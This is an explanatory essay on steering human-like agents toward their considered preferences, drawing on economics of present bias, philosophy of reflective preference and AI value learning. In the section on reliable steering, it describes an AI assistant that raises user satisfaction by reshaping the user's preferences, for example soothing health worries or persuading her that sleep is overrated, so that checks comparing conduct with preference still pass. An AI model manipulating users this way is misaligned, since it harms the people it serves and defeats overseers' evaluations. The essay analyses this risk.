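# Steering human-like agents toward their considered preferences rather than their momentary ones

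## The question and the different things an agent can be said to want

People often want one thing at the moment of choice and another when they think it over. Economists and philosophers have long studied this gap. Computer scientists began studying it when software started choosing what people watch and read, and some now expect artificial agents to have conflicting wants of their own. The practical question is whether anyone can reliably steer an agent toward what it prefers on reflection. Steering here means changing the agent's surroundings, options, feedback or training so that its behaviour moves toward a chosen standard.

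A woman decides over breakfast to be asleep by eleven that night. At half past ten she gets into bed with her phone and opens a video app. At eleven a clip ends, the next one starts by itself, and she mutters "just one more". She says it again at midnight and puts the phone down at one. In the morning, tired and annoyed, she locks it in a drawer and leaves the key with a neighbour until the weekend.

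Her habit is ordinary. Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues (2014) named it in *Bedtime procrastination*, defining it as failing to go to bed at the intended time when nothing external prevents it. They surveyed 177 adults, excluding night-shift workers and people with sleep disorders, and the average answer was 2.8 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). The respondents came from an online marketplace for small jobs, so the figure shows that the habit is familiar, but not how many people have it. She isn't putting off sleep because she dislikes it. Procrastinators usually put off chores, but most people enjoy sleeping, as *An Exploratory Study on Sleep Procrastination* points out.

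A late night does not by itself prove an inner conflict, though. *Relationship between Problematic Smartphone Use, Sleep Quality and Bedtime Procrastination* cites interview research that distinguished deliberate, unconscious and planned delay. If she had decided at breakfast to stay up until one o'clock for a film, she would have been following her plan, and there would be nothing to correct.

### Four answers to "what does she want?"

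If someone watches a video, we might infer that she wanted to watch it. Economists call a preference inferred from choice a revealed preference. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. Most video platforms rely on revealed preferences because choices are what they can record.

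A platform that measures only session length cannot tell a satisfied viewer from a regretful one, even if its owners care only about the viewer's happiness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as two selves, one impulsive and one forward-looking. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one. The forward-looking self gets to decide whether to leave only when a video doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. Suppose one viewer wants about ten videos, watches ten and stops, while another has had enough after five but watches five more on impulse. Their sessions are the same length, though the second viewer watched more than she wanted by the standard of her forward-looking self, whose preferences the paper assumes are her actual ones. Someone who thinks the impulsive self's preferences count equally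 could accept the model's math and still disagree that her session should be called regretful.

One way to find out what a viewer wants is to ask her. Her answer is her stated preference, and it will depend on when she is asked. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a fictional meeting at a technology company. One executive proposes occasionally interrupting users to ask whether they are doing what they most want to be doing. Another proposes having them look back over a timeline and rate how well each activity matched their ideal self. A viewer might well answer yes to the first question at midnight and give the same two hours of viewing a low rating at breakfast, and she could be sincere both times.

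A third answer is that she wants whatever felt rewarding. The clips were funny, and her brain presumably registered them as good, which helps to explain why she will open the app tomorrow. But it is odd to call that reward her preference, since she can know that the clips felt good and still wish she had gone to sleep.

The fourth thing an agent can be said to want is what she would stand by on reflection. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, define considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. Strictly, that describes an idealised preference, which is what a person would prefer under specified better conditions, whether or not she ever reaches them. The more modest notion requires only that she reflects with the relevant facts in view and without passing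 pressure, and would stand by the result. A momentary preference is what she favours at the moment of choice, influenced by what is near, vivid or felt. Philosophers disagree about what reflection must include before its results deserve any authority.

Reflection may also reveal more than one preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The viewer wants the next clip. She also wants to be rested for work, and perhaps sees herself as someone who keeps up with her friends, who all talk about these videos. That goal and that self-image can conflict at noon as easily as at midnight, so she may not have a single considered preference.

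### Two distinctions, easily confused

Writers often contrast "revealed" preferences with "considered" ones, as Lazar and colleagues do, but this contrast combines two distinctions. The first is whether an observer relies on what the viewer does or on what she says as evidence. The second is what state she is in when she does or says it. All four combinations occur within a day of her life.

| | Revealed by a choice | Stated in words |
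|---|---|---|
| **Momentary** | Letting the next video play at 11:40 | "Just one more" |
| **Considered** | Locking the phone away in the morning | Telling a friend at lunch that she wants to be asleep by eleven |

A user who locks her phone in a drawer is making a choice, just as she is when she watches videos at midnight. Locking it away is a commitment device, an arrangement by which an agent restricts or penalises its own later choices, and it is decent evidence of what she prefers when she isn't using the app. She is as sincere when she says "just one more" as when she talks to a friend, so adding surveys won't correct a platform's view of what she wants if they appear at midnight. Behaviour can be good evidence too, but platforms see a great deal of what she does at midnight and almost never see her lock the phone away.

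The bottom row of the table needs care because a person can lock a phone away in a fit of guilt after four hours' sleep, and guilt is a passing pressure too. Regret can also mislead, since, as the ethicist in Lyngs and colleagues' dialogue objects, the user might have regretted the alternative even more. The time of day is a clue, but a preference is considered if the person still holds it once she is calm and knows what she would give up for it.

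The table has no cell for what felt rewarding, because reward is part of the process that produces wants, rather than a choice or a report.

### Rewards, desires and machines that infer them

A reward signal is a moment-by-moment score used to update a learning agent's behaviour or desires, and a reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each situation produces. The viewer's built-in reward function presumably concerns novelty, company and other things much older than short videos, but the videos happen to trigger it. After enough evenings, the mere thought of opening the app attracts her. That attraction is a learned desire, meaning an acquired disposition to find a plan or outcome attractive. A learned desire guides action and may differ from the reward that shaped it.

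In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, explains the relation by imagining an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. If the agent valued an outcome at ten points and the reward signal comes in at minus five, the demon lowers the desire. The demon doesn't understand what the desires are about, so it works by rules of thumb. An agent of this kind therefore makes plans about the things it has come to desire, which are generally not the reward signal itself. The viewer, for example, wants the clip at some times and sleep at others, but she isn't trying to raise a score in her head.

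In value learning, a machine infers what people value from their choices, statements or ratings, whereas older approaches gave it a fixed goal. The late-night example shows why this is hard. Patrick Butlin makes the general point in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* that people treat things as valuable in many ways: through choices, through attitudes such as desires and evaluative beliefs, through the values that learning systems in the brain assign to actions, and through innate reward functions. A designer has to specify which of these the machine should learn.

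The innate reward function has some appeal as a target, since on Butlin's account people learn their other values from it. Food and some kinds of social contact are rewards in this sense, whereas people have to learn to value books or a particular friend. A life rich in such rewards would probably contain good relationships and, if progress in learning is itself rewarding, some knowledge and skill. Butlin also gives reasons for doubt. On one reading of the theory, a life of direct brain stimulation would count as highly rewarding. Psychologists widely accept that people learn values through several systems, which may not share one reward function, and people may have no such function at all. The problem in the viewer's case is simpler, since a machine that served her innate reward function might keep showing her videos.

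### What makes an agent human-like

Here, an agent is human-like if it learns its desires from built-in rewards, can judge those desires, and can have desires that conflict. Some of its desires are endorsed desires, which it wants to have and act on, and others are urges that it disowns. An agent that couldn't judge its desires might still swing between them, but no one could steer it toward the ones it approves of.

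People clearly have the last two features. Byrnes gives an example of conflict much like the viewer's, in which someone wants to start the day early but also wants to keep their head on the pillow. He thinks such conflicts are inevitable because desires are updated crudely in a complicated world, which leaves the same plan attractive under one description and repellent under another. For the viewer, "one more clip" and "five hours' sleep before the meeting" can describe the same act. Whether people have the first feature is more contentious. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, including compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. If he is right, the viewer's wish to sleep and her wish to watch both come from that reward function, and only her own judgment ranks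 one above the other. Butlin's doubts about whether people have a single reward function also apply here.

Brain-like AI is a hypothetical system that learns and thinks on principles similar to the brain's. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the design it would copy, in which one part learns from experience and another, mostly hardwired, sets the goals and reward signals. Such a system would have the first feature by construction and, Byrnes argues, would also have conflicting desires. Whether it would judge its desires, and by what standard, depends on what its programmers put in the reward function. Byrnes hopes to borrow from human social and moral drives, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he says that what code to write is an unsolved problem.

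Language models fit this picture less well. Byrnes argues that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which makes them a different class of algorithm from one that builds its desires out of reward. Developers also train them on rewards, but the models have no innate drives comparable to hunger or the need for company. They still have preferences in a limited, behavioural sense. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference as a disposition to choose and makes no claim about feeling. In the study, twenty models had to choose between two tasks and then begin the one they had picked. When the choice was between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. Wang and colleagues doubt that training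 objectives explain this pattern, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. More capable models chose more consistently. Several models also strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position, a bias that the researchers had to remove statistically.

Evidence that a language model judges its own impulses is thinner. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes an agent that could gather coins by going back into rooms. In one run, it wrote that it needed to "resist the temptation" to do so, stopped in the hallway, and then logged growing "frustration" at its own "overthinking". But this was a single run, and a system that learns by imitating people will have seen many sentences about resisting temptation. A more consistent finding was that rewards disrupted the agent's stated preferences, but this gap between words and conduct could exist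 in a system that doesn't endorse any of its wants.

### What reliable steering would require

Suppose the viewer installs an assistant to get her to bed. To steer her reliably, the assistant must have the right target and affect what she does. If it turns off the screen at eleven every night, it will work against her considered preference on a night when she had planned to watch a film past eleven. A reminder to go to bed may have the right target, but it doesn't help if she reads it, agrees with it and swipes it away.

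The effect also has to last, and one good week is weak evidence that it will, particularly as the habit may reinforce itself. *The relationship among college students' mobile phone addiction, bedtime procrastination* found that problematic phone use and late bedtimes each predicted the other over time, though this does not prove that either causes the other.

The fourth requirement, and the least obvious, is that success must not come from changing the target. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health turns out to produce more of that than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. The viewer's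 assistant could do the same by persuading her, over some weeks, that sleep is overrated. Her conduct would then match her considered preference, and the assistant would pass any test that checked only for agreement between the two. Such influence may also be hard to detect. Ashton and Franklin warn that a recommender's predictions may improve because it has learned more about its users, because the users have changed as they would have anyway, or because it has trained them, and that these causes are hard to tell apart.

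Fixing her preferences as they were on the day of installation would not solve the problem. She might learn that she does well on six hours of sleep, or take a job that starts at noon, and the old bedtime would no longer suit her. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success for an AI when a person's preferences can change. Every one either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing. Kanwal and Tran doubt that an assistant could stay neutral, because asking people what they want helps to form the answer. They would judge the process by which preferences change, including whether the person endorses it on reflection and whether it is free of manipulation. That is a sensible test for the viewer's assistant, but it relies on her reflective judgment, which the assistant may have influenced.

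## What makes a preference momentary

At breakfast the viewer wants to be asleep by eleven, but at eleven she wants to watch another clip. By then she is more tired, the phone is in her hand, and a video is already playing. Economists have mostly studied a simpler change, which is how soon she would experience each result of her choice. At breakfast, the clip and the effects of losing sleep were both in the future, but at eleven the clip is a second away and the effects are still a night away.

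### How plans reverse

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people who make the best spending plan they can will keep to it if they are free to reconsider. He concluded that they generally won't, even if their desires and means turn out just as they expected.

The trouble comes from discounting, which means giving a benefit less weight because it lies in the future. Strotz might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, a reason that applies equally in March and August. But he might also care more about the date simply because it is getting closer, which can upset his plans by changing how he weighs it against other dates. Strotz proved that people are sure to keep preferring their original plans only if they discount at a constant rate, so that each extra day of delay cuts a benefit's weight by the same proportion.

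Experiments with animals, and later with people, suggested that discounting is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives an example in which a reward *d* days away has a weight of 1/(1 + *d*). Someone who discounts like this takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts for only $55. If both payments are 30 days further off, the weights are 1/31 and 1/32, and the person prefers the $110. But on the thirtieth day the $100 is available at once, and the person takes it.

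Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), replaced the curve with a formula that is easier to work with, which Phelps and Pollak had proposed in 1968 for a model of altruism between generations:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Uₜ is the value of a plan as the person sees it at time *t*. The small *u*'s are the utilities, or benefits minus costs, that the plan brings in each period, starting with the current one. The discount factor δ is the share of its weight that a benefit keeps with each period of delay. The other factor, β, applies once to everything after the current period. If β is 1, the person discounts at a constant rate and keeps to her plans. If it is below 1, she has present bias, which means she gives extra weight to what happens now. Economists call this model quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

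Suppose the viewer's β is 0.5 and her δ is 1, so she halves the value of everything that isn't happening now and does no other discounting. Another hour of videos gives her 6 units of enjoyment at the time and 10 units of tiredness tomorrow. In the morning, she values the hour at 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 and plans to skip it. At eleven that night, she values it at 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 and watches. The hour is as enjoyable and as tiring as she expected.

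A person can be impatient without being present-biased. Suppose that β is 1, δ is 0.5, and the morning, eleven o'clock and the next day are three successive periods. The hour is now worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = +0.5 from the morning, and +1 at eleven. This viewer cares little about tomorrow, and her friends may think she is being foolish, but her preference hasn't reversed, because she plans to stay up and then does.

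### Naive and sophisticated planners

Whether the viewer does anything about her present bias depends on whether she predicts it. A naive planner assumes that at eleven she will judge the hour as she judges it in the morning. She expects to stop without help, so she sees no reason to arrange a lock. A sophisticated planner has the same β but predicts that at eleven she will value the hour at +1. She knows that without a lock she will watch, which is worth −2 to her now, and that with one she will sleep, which is worth 0. She would therefore accept up to 2 units of trouble this morning to have the phone locked away tonight.

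Only the sophisticated planner has a use for a commitment device. A viewer without present bias can follow her plan without one. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) gives the example of paying a personal trainer to get you out of bed at six, which a fully rational agent would never do.

Instead of using a lock, the viewer could promise to pay a friend a forfeit if she watches after eleven. If she must pay immediately, any forfeit above 1 unit will stop her. If she pays the next day, it must be above 2, because at eleven she values everything in the future at half. She could also set the forfeit too low by misjudging her β. If she thinks it is 0.55, she expects to gain only 0.5 from watching and might choose an immediate forfeit of 0.75. At eleven the gain turns out to be 1, so she watches anyway and has to pay the forfeit.

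Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference by simulating two walkers who, when they set out for lunch, prefer a vegetarian café to a donut shop. The naive walker takes the shortest route, which passes the donut shop, and eats there. The sophisticated walker foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If there were no such route, she might give in sooner, heading straight for an even closer donut shop because she would expect to give in anyway. Strotz used the term "consistent planning" for the general policy of choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. For example, a viewer with no lock who knows she will be up until midnight might cancel tomorrow's early run.

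Strotz's examples of commitment include Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return, and his choice to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine. Laibson added assets that are hard to sell. In his model, consumers must start selling such an asset one period before they get the money, so they can't use it to satisfy an immediate temptation. By his count, over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 were illiquid. That doesn't show that Americans held all these assets to restrain themselves, since people also buy houses to live in, and Laibson acknowledged that illiquid assets can have other attractions, such as high returns.

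Binding arrangements don't always serve a person's considered preferences. Strotz pointed out that buying on credit is often a commitment to bear future costs for a present pleasure. A viewer who signs up for a year of a video service at midnight has restricted her later choices, but it would be odd to treat the contract as evidence of what she wants on reflection.

### How large is present bias?

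A β of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy, but it is far from what experiments usually find. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) reports a seven-week study of 102 people recruited through a laboratory at Berkeley. Participants transcribed rows of blurry Greek letters and completed lines in Tetris, dull tasks that each took a little under a minute. In the first week, they divided tasks between the second and third weeks at five different exchange rates, so that doing one task sooner might save them half a task later, or one and a half. When the second week arrived, they made the same choices again. The researchers then picked one choice at random, and participants had to do the work it specified to earn a $100 bonus at the end.

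The 80 participants in the main analysis had planned to do an average of 26.6 tasks on the earlier date, but when it came they chose 24.1, about 9% fewer. This corresponds to a β of 0.89. When the same people divided sums of money between dates, their β was about 0.97, and it was even closer to 1 when the researchers used only the three-week delays. The 2015 published version, *Working over Time*, reports the same contrast.

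Money may be a poor test, because getting $20 today doesn't mean enjoying it today. People can save it, or borrow against a later payment. They can't do either with an hour of boredom, and the viewer can't with an hour of sleep, so the effort result is the better guide to her behavior. But that result is an average, and participants differed a lot. Over half showed present bias about work, while 29% showed the opposite bias and took on more work when the day came. The researchers also couldn't predict someone's bias about work from their bias about money, because the correlation between the two was close to zero.

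In the fourth week, Augenblick and colleagues offered participants a commitment device that raised the chance that their advance choice would be the one that counted from 10% to 90%. When the device was free, 59% took it. That alone is weak evidence that people know about their bias, because people who didn't care either way might have split about evenly. But those who took it had earlier cut the work due that day by 3.6 tasks on average, against 0.9 for the rest, as one would expect if some people do know. Hardly anyone would give up even 25 cents for the device. The reversals amounted to only a couple of minutes of work, so preventing them was worth little.

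Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this kind of allocation task. About 77% of the estimates were below 1. The overall average was 0.95 in a model that allows for several estimates from the same study. The averages for money and effort depend on the statistical method:

| Estimate of average β | Money | Effort |
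|---|---|---|
| Weighted by precision | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Allowing for several estimates per study | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Corrected for selective reporting, by modelling which results get published | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Corrected, by relying on the most precise studies | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Corrected, by extrapolating to a perfectly precise study | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The last three rows try to correct for researchers or journals holding back results that show no present bias. Imai and colleagues take 0.90 to 0.93 as the corrected range for effort. With the method in the bottom row, present bias about effort almost vanishes, but the effort figures rest on only 24 estimates from nine studies, too few to settle which correction to trust. In their 2021 article, Imai and colleagues conclude that the difference between money and effort is weaker after correction.

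The usual experiments may also understate the bias. Each second-week choice in the Berkeley study had less than a one in ten chance of being the one that counted, so its consequences were immediate but uncertain. Reddinger (2025) had workers allocate thirty to fifty minutes of tasks two days ahead and again when the work was imminent, and found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain. This result comes from a job market paper and needs to be replicated. In the money studies, Imai and colleagues found more present bias when participants got the "immediate" payment before leaving the experiment than when it came later that day, so the period that people treat as "now" may be quite short.

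With a β of 0.9, the viewer would go to bed, because at eleven the hour would be worth 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3. She would reverse her plan only if the hour gave her between 9 and 10 units. So either her present bias is much stronger than the average measured for dull work, or something else is keeping her up.

### Pulls that the formula leaves out

One candidate is the effort of resisting, which the formula leaves out. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that economists had discussed inconsistency and commitment without dealing directly with self-control, and divided a person into a far-sighted planner and a series of short-sighted doers. Peysakhovich's version has a fast, automatic system 1, which produces the impulse to eat a donut, and a slower, more deliberate system 2, which can override that impulse with effort. Say system 2 assigns a value of 1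 to a kale smoothie and −1 to a donut, and the effort of turning down the donut subtracts 1.5. The dieter drinks the smoothie, since 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 is better than −1. If there were no donut in the house, she would have nothing to resist and would get the full 1.

So someone who always resists may still want a lock on her phone to spare herself the effort, though on Laibson's formula she would have no use for one. Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, also explain evidence that people find temptation harder to resist when their minds are busy with something else. On Laibson's formula, a busy mind should make no difference if β is fixed.

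People sometimes resist a temptation that is in full view, even when nothing prevents them from giving in. *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, by the psychologist George Ainslie, argues that quasi-hyperbolic discounting has difficulty predicting this, and that the original hyperbolic curve does better. But with that curve, one can no longer predict a unique choice from a person's past incentives.

Bodily states also affect choices. In Read and van Leeuwen's 1998 snack experiment, which Augenblick and colleagues cite, people changed their earlier choice of snack when they unexpectedly got to choose again. Nearness might explain this, but so might hunger. The two explanations lead to different predictions about someone who orders next week's food while hungry. If only nearness matters, hunger should make no difference to the order, because none of the food is available now. If people tend to assume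 that they will feel next week as they feel today, which economists call projection bias, the hungry person will order something richer. To guard against this bias, the Berkeley researchers made everyone do ten tasks of each kind before every round of choices, so that people always chose with the same fresh experience of the work.

A third possibility is that the viewer isn't enjoying the clips much. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates wanting, the pull toward a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but people can want something without liking it much. Present bias exaggerates the importance of a real pleasure. If the clips have become so dull that the hour gives her only 2 units, then even with a β of 0.5 it is worth 2 − 5 = −3 at eleven, and present bias alone would predict that she stops. If she keeps tapping while telling herself that the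 videos are boring, wanting without much liking is the better explanation, and hiding the thumbnails might help her more than a forfeit would.

Habit can also make a preference momentary. An agent can choose by planning, working out what each action would lead to, or by habit, repeating whatever has turned out well before. Computer scientists call these model-based and model-free control. Peysakhovich reports the view that system 1 is best understood as model-free. After a few donuts it has learned that donuts are delicious, but it never learns the harm of breaking a diet, because that harm comes too late to be connected with the donut.

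An early flight would help to tell habit from present bias. Suppose it raises the harm of a late night from 10 to 14. A present-biased viewer who plans will take this into account and go to bed, since 6 − 0.5 × 14 = −1. A viewer acting from habit may know about the flight and still open the app, because nothing she has learned from past evenings has changed. The two would behave the same way on an ordinary night, so a record of ordinary nights can't show which kind of viewer someone is.

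### Reversals that are not mistakes

Strotz's argument applies only when a person's tastes and knowledge have not changed unexpectedly. When they have, as often happens, the person may have no reason to regret breaking a plan.

New information is the easiest case. At ten o'clock the viewer's manager cancels the morning meeting, which reduces the downside of a late hour from 10 to 4, so she stays up. She would have planned to do so if she had known at breakfast, since 0.5 × (6 − 4) = +1. The cancellation changed her choice, but her preferences about when to stay up are the same as before.

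Fatigue is harder to judge. Suppose she had planned to go running at nine but comes home exhausted. If exhaustion would make the run miserable, she would have chosen at breakfast to skip it had she foreseen the day. But tiredness may also make it harder to start a run she would still be glad to have done, and it may convince her that she won't feel like running on Saturday either. She skips the run in either case, so it helps to ask her the next day, once she has slept, whether she would skip it again in the same condition.

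If she has really changed her mind, what she wants for other dates should change too. Suppose she has decided over several weeks that late evenings online with her friends are worth some tiredness. She will then want them next Thursday as well as tonight, and she will say so at breakfast. If she wants to stay up tonight but be asleep by eleven every other night, it is probably because tonight is near. A late night she planned in advance for a special occasion, like Strotz's birthday champagne, is an exception.

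Asking about other dates won't reveal every momentary preference. A hungry person who orders rich food for next week would give the same answer for today, and may disagree with both answers after lunch. Her preference is momentary even though it doesn't favour the present. Someone has to ask her again when she is no longer hungry to find that out.

These cases also bear on how firmly people should bind themselves. Strotz asked why people don't commit themselves more often. He answered that they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they will give something up to keep their options open. For example, someone who locks their phone in a drawer until the weekend because of a meeting can't get it back early if the meeting is cancelled.

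## What makes a preference considered

Asking the viewer again once she has slept and eaten removes some of the pressures on her answer. But a calm person can still be ignorant, or can repeat what her parents told her about idleness without having thought about it. Some philosophers also require her to endorse the desire she acts on, while others require the desire to survive full knowledge of the facts. Researchers who want a machine to work out people's preferences have tended to specify a procedure instead.

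These accounts can imply the same thing about an ordinary late night but different things about harder cases, such as an addict who is glad to be addicted, a woman whose upbringing taught her to approve of her own subordination to her husband, or someone who would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of two arguments she heard first. Each account must also explain why second thoughts should count for more than first ones, and whether third thoughts count for even more.

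### Endorsing a desire

Harry Frankfurt set out the endorsement view in a 1971 essay, which Watson (1982) reprinted in the anthology *Free Will*. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have a certain desire a second-order desire. He is mainly interested in second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to move you to act. A therapist might want to crave a drug so as to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. His second-order desire is not a volition. The viewer has a second-order volition if she wants her wish for sleep to beat her wish for another clip.

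Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. The wanton addict may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. His craving is an endorsed desire because he wants to be moved by it, and Frankfurt says he therefore takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have stopped.

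People can endorse a desire without thinking it through, though, so an endorsed desire need not be a considered preference. Frankfurt was writing about freedom and responsibility rather than good judgment, and he allowed that people can be capricious in forming their second-order volitions. The willing addict endorses his desire for the drug, but he may never have asked what it is doing to his heart. If people come to endorse a desire by imagining that others would approve of it, their endorsement may not even start from a judgment.

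Frankfurt's account also faces a regress. If second-order volitions settle which first-order desire should win, something has to settle conflicts among the second-order volitions. The viewer may want her wish for sleep to win, and may also want to be the kind of person who follows her whims. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the regress by committing herself decisively to one desire, after which no question about higher orders remains. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, called this arbitrary. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it only adds another competing desire to the conflict. A person could also be as indifferent to her second-order volitions as the wanton addict is to his cravings.

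Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, or judging it worthwhile. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing any value in the injury. A person's values are the ends and principles she would say make up a good life if she were calm and not deceiving herself. These judgments are usually about actions rather than desires. The viewer decides that she should go to bed, and for that reason wants to act on her wish for sleep. She may value the clips too. Watson points out that people value eating partly because they get hungry, so a pleasure can depend on an appetite and still be worth having.

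Watson doesn't need an endless series, because on his account the viewer can question some of her values only by relying on others, so she can never question them all at once. He can also say more than Frankfurt about the willing addict. Some desires make their object seem worth pursuing only while they last. If the addict praises the drug only when he craves it, he doesn't value it, but if he still praises it when he doesn't crave it, Watson has no grounds for disagreeing with Frankfurt.

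The woman who approves of her own subordination is a harder case. Watson distinguishes a person's values from attitudes left by her upbringing, such as a recoil from divorce even when she sees no justification for staying married. The distinction helps if the woman would reject her subordination once she thought about it, but not if her upbringing also shaped how she thinks. In his introduction to the 1982 anthology, Watson suggested that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to like their lives, might pass Frankfurt's test, and he conceded that his own account has the same problem. Neither philosopher's account helps much with the person who hears the two arguments, because she could make a decisive commitment, or state her values in a cool moment, after hearing them in either order.

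### Correcting a desire

A thoughtless addict seems to need information. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. But what an informed person wants for herself can be a poor guide to what an uninformed person should want. For example, someone who already knows everything has no wish to learn more, even though an ordinary person may badly need to.

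Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this difficulty by turning the informed person into an advisor. He imagines a version of a person who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and who reasons faultlessly about means and ends. He then asks what this version would want the actual person to want if he were about to take that person's place. The answer is an idealised preference, since nobody has such knowledge. Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His informed self knows both things and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, even knowing how unpleasant he would find them.

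Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, not because of the advisor's opinion. The same facts would also explain why another traveller in the same state, who happens to want clear fluids, recovers while Lonnie stays listless. An advisor is useful because he would take all of these facts into account.

The advisor would know the state of the willing addict's heart, what withdrawal feels like, and what the addict's life would be like a year after it. The advisor might well want him to lose his craving, even though he endorses it. But this depends on the facts about this particular man. Railton accepts that some people may need rather unappealing things to flourish, and he thinks it would be wishful thinking to rule this out.

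Information can also help the woman who approves of her subordination if she approves because of false beliefs, such as that she couldn't manage money. But if she wants to defer to her husband for its own sake, there may be no mistake to correct. Railton treats reason as instrumental, meaning that it serves a person's ends and does not dictate them. Learning how her upbringing produced her wish might weaken it, but if it didn't, Railton would have to count deference as part of her good.

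The order of arguments threatens the account more directly, because it casts doubt on whether there is a fact about what the informed self would want. Suppose the viewer hears a sleep researcher explain how late nights harm concentration and a sociologist explain how online friendships protect people from loneliness. If the sleep researcher goes first, the sociologist seems to be making excuses, but if the sociologist goes first, the sleep researcher seems to be scolding. She learns the same facts in either order but weighs them differently.

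Railton saw this difficulty. People can often say how a small change in belief would change a desire, as when Lonnie learns about the milk. A large change in belief is a sequence of small ones, so it may be possible to work out, step by step, what a fully informed person would want. This works only if the order of the steps makes no difference, which Railton called "a big 'if'". He also suggested that all of a person's beliefs together might determine her desires, because people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires. He acknowledged that this was another big "if", and it would fail for someone like the viewer who hears the two talks. Railton did allow for an advisor who finds several options equally good, but the viewer might have either of two advisors, each confident that the other was wrong.

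### Whether one mind can know all the lives

David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same fact can be presented vividly in different ways. The viewer could learn what a short night does to her from a statistic, from a film of herself dozing in a meeting, or from a joke. These would affect her differently, and the idea of full information doesn't settle which of them she should have in mind when she decides.

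David Sobel's 1994 objection is about comparing whole lives. To judge a life properly, an advisor would need to know what it is like to live it, and a written report may not be enough. She could try living the lives one after another, but the earlier ones would affect her experience of the later ones. Someone who has seen the world can't find out what a sheltered life is like for a person who has never known anything else. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. But she would then be judging the lives as someone who remembers them all, a point of view that nobody had while living them.

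Connie Rosati extended this criticism in 1995, arguing that what a person can appreciate depends partly on her character, so the traits that let her appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. Rosati also questioned why anyone should listen to such an advisor. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An advisor who has lived a thousand lives might care about very different things from the person she advises. Sobel suggested that the advisor might see a return to her ordinary, ignorant state much as we would see severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

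Railton had anticipated part of this. He admitted that giving someone full information might alter the interests we hoped to discover, and that the advisor might be unable to set her own desires aside. But he compared this to a measurement problem. Asking ordinary people about their preferences also changes those preferences somewhat, and we don't conclude that they have none. If the facts about Lonnie's body are what make fluids good for him, an advisor who misreads those facts is mistaken about what is good for him.

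That reply is a good one in the dehydration case. It is less convincing about what a person wants for its own sake, because it is harder to identify a fact that the advisor could misread. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, focuses on intrinsic value and argues that the analysis can hardly achieve all its goals.

Rosati also claimed that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so can't deal properly with the question of what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the viewer admires people who are patient with their friends, her advisor would start from that ideal even on days when she falls short of it.

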